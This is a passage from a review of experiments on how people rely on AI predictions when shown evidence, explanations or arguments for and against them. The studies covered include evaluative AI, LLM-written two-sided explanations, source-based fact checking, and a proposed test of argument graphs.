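| Disagreed with the model when it was right (%) | 17.8 | 41.3 | 24.4 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

Hiding the prediction seems to explain the fall in over-reliance, since both groups that did not see it improved by about the same amount. The evidence on the other prices prevented most of the under-reliance that hiding the prediction would otherwise have caused. All three groups took about 18 minutes.

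The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's confidence in an answer and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. The third group had significantly better scores, but this could reflect more sensible confidence as well as more correct answers. By Le and colleagues' formula, someone 50% confident in every answer would score 0.25, which is better than any group's average.

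The benefit also depends on how often the model is wrong. People who saw evidence on every price agreed with wrong predictions about 21 percentage points less often than the first group, but also with right ones about 7 points less often. If these rates held elsewhere, the design would increase the number of appropriate decisions only when the model was wrong more than a quarter of the time. The experiment had no group that saw the prediction alone, so it cannot show whether the first group's evidence helped or harmed them.

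Le and colleagues then asked 95 other people to explain each choice in writing. For 10 of the 12 houses, people who saw evidence on every price mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups. People who saw unlabelled evidence often ignored it and relied on what they knew about houses.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) included the missing groups. In it, 375 people in Germany read 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income. A simple statistical model supplied the recommendations, and SHAP values supplied the evidence for and against, shown as charts and text. People in the evaluative AI group had to click to see the evidence for each side.

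| Group | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation alone | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence alone | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The groups' Brier scores did not differ statistically significantly, but all three groups with evidence were slower than the two without it. Kornowicz concludes that people engaged only superficially with the evidence. That may overstate the problem, because 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group opened the evidence on both sides for all four individuals. But they usually opened the two sides within seconds of each other, so they were not testing a hunch in the way evaluative AI is designed to support.

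The task gave participants little opportunity to benefit from seeing reasons for and against. It had only two possible answers, so evidence that someone earns more than the median was also evidence against the alternative, and there was no third hypothesis to explore. The model was also only slightly more accurate than unaided people, with a Brier score of 0.178 compared with 0.200 (lower is better), which left little room for its evidence to help. Each person made only four estimates, so the scores were noisy, and the study did not measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

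### The threshold for saying yes

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for effects that don't show up in accuracy. Their 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a proposed theme, such as a category that links some of the words, was present. After ten practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more without it. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation that was right 70% of the time: one saw it alone, one with an explanation, and one with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

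Benk and Miller analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell real themes from false ones (sensitivity, d′) from how much evidence they need before they say yes (the criterion, c). If H is the share of real themes a person accepts and F is the share of false ones, then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × (Z(H) + Z(F))

The function Z converts a percentage into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who accepts 69% of real themes and 31% of false ones has a sensitivity of 1 and a neutral criterion of 0. Someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 16% of false ones has the same sensitivity but a stricter criterion of 0.5. If half the themes are real, the two people are right 69% and 67% of the time, so accuracy would barely distinguish them.

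The five groups did not differ significantly in Brier score or sensitivity. But compared with the group without AI, the criterion was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation, and 0.21 lower with a recommendation and the exploration tool. With the exploration tool alone it was 0.09 lower, which was not significant. Offering alternatives next to a recommendation therefore did not cancel the recommendation's effect.

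This shift, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, was not necessarily harmful. The baseline criterion in their analysis was 1.16, which is very strict. With a sensitivity of 1, lowering the criterion from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the share of real themes that people accept from 25% to 37%, and the share of false ones from 5% to 9%. That would be an improvement if missing a real theme were as bad as accepting a false one, but a serious problem if each false acceptance meant accusing an innocent person. The difference between having a recommendation and only having evidence was small, at 0.10 with standard errors of 0.06. The evidence group took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

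### Arguments written by language models

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on something close to the first layer of an argumentative LLM, which is one argument for a claim and one against it. The experiment split 80 people into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, an old model by current standards, and its one-sided explanations were right about 78% of the claims. The table shows the percentage of people's judgements that were correct.

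| What people saw | When the one-sided explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 |
| One-sided explanation, including a verdict | 87 | 35 |
| Explanations for and against | 73 | 56 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87 | 43 |

Compared with a one-sided explanation, seeing both sides raised people's accuracy by 21 points when the model was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the model was right. At those rates, two-sided explanations would lead to more correct judgements overall only if the model was wrong more than 40% of the time. People also did no better with two-sided explanations than with the passages.

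People could often judge the two explanations only by how convincing each sounded, and 42% of their written reasons mentioned this. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The supporting explanation repeated the false ranking and attributed it to Wikipedia, while the opposing one correctly put Torre fifth. A reader without the passages could not tell which explanation was accurate. In another 27% of the written reasons, people noted that both explanations supported the same answer. Sometimes the model had failed to argue its assigned side, which gave readers a useful clue that a more capable model might not provide.

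Newer experiments with stronger models show people several possible answers with a reason for each, but no reasons against. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people the two likeliest answers from GPT-5-mini on questions where the model had low confidence. On 122 test questions, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. People tended to fixate on the first answer and discount the second, even when it was correct.

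Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to prevent this by showing three answers in random order without the model's confidence. Three people voted on each of 3,957 AI safety questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that the AI model Claude Sonnet got wrong by itself, and rose by 7.3 points on the others.

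Even when a correct answer was on the list, people often missed it. In a set of questions about detecting lies, when the model's top answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, only 11% of those who chose a listed answer picked the right one, which is worse than guessing. Listing the answers in random order removes position as a cue, but the wrong answer can still come with the most convincing reason. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of conditions doesn't establish cause and effect. Showing objections to each answer might have helped, but neither they nor Xu and colleagues tested this.

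### Showing the sources instead

People can also judge an output from the underlying documents. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested ten versions of an assistant for checking facts in AI-written sentences. People relied too much on versions that showed the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence. A version that showed only search results and quotations helped people when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong.

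Their system accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and passed the other 280 of 1,918 sentences to people. With the search results and quotations, the combined accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people worked without assistance and 87.7% for the AI alone. As people improved with practice, however, the quotations stopped helping and the versions that showed the AI's opinion became harmful.

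Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess eight AI verdicts, half of them wrong, on factual claims. For each verdict, people chose either to use it or to do more research. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

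People said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions and the AI's explanation in 52%. All but three opened at least one document during the study, and 64% opened both for every claim. This is good evidence that people value sources and will read them if they are one click away. People accepted 73% of correct verdicts and 36% of wrong ones, with no significant difference between the three groups. The study does not show that the sources improved these decisions, because all three groups had them. People also treated statistics as a sign of reliability, although the researchers had removed the names of the sources.

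### Why the results differ

Whether reasons help depends partly on whether readers can check them. Cohen and colleagues also gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, with an AI that was right on 60% of them. People got 48.5% right when they saw only the AI's answer and 72.5% when they also saw a one-sided explanation from a language model. The explanation made them more likely to accept correct answers (89% against 63%) and to replace wrong ones with the right answer (48% against 28%). An LSAT question contains everything readers need to check the explanation. On the visual puzzles, where readers had to match words to shapes, people with written explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's errors.

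Predictions about people's lives are harder to check. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict either a person's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw a one-sided explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but people who saw them followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. A story about why a student will fail can be sensible and still be wrong. The same is true of explanations for house prices, but Le and colleagues found a benefit there, so the difficulty of checking cannot fully explain the lack of benefit here.

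A visible verdict seems to make people check less. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who had both the passages and an explanation with a wrong verdict were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. Warren and colleagues found no such harm from explanations, perhaps because their participants had two documents to read, while Si's had ten passages averaging 188 words each. Warren's participants could also choose to do more research, while Si's had to answer true or false.

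Effort also affects the results. Reading the passages took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation. People paid by the task have a reason to choose the quicker option. Kornowicz tried to counter this with a bonus of up to £6 for four estimates, but a doctor who is responsible for a diagnosis has much stronger reasons to look at both sides.

Hardly any of the evidence comes from experts. Miller proposed evaluative AI for accountable people making infrequent, important decisions, but the participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public recruited online. Experts might notice a false argument that persuades a novice, or they might dismiss good evidence because it conflicts with their first impression. Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but were just as likely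 to lower their threshold. These participants, whom Benk and Miller call experts, were members of the public with more relevant knowledge, so the finding may not apply to a forensic analyst or a radiologist.

### Formal argument graphs

None of these experiments used a formal argument graph. Participants saw lists of weighted features, short texts or source documents, without links between reasons or strengths computed from such links. The closest comparison is the study of Graphionale, whose graphs had supports and objections but no argument strengths.

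A search for controlled user studies of QBAF-based systems, such as ArgLLM-App, found only technical papers. Dejl and colleagues, for example, did not test ArgEval with doctors. The results for lists of reasons don't show whether graphs help. A graph might help people notice that one reason undermines another, but it might also make a false argument look more rigorous, or take so long to read that people skip to the verdict.

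An experiment to separate these effects would need to show the same arguments as a flat list and as a graph, each with and without the computed verdict. It would also need a group that saw only the verdict. Another group would be able to edit the graph, and researchers would need to count how many wrong verdicts it fixed and how many right ones it overturned.
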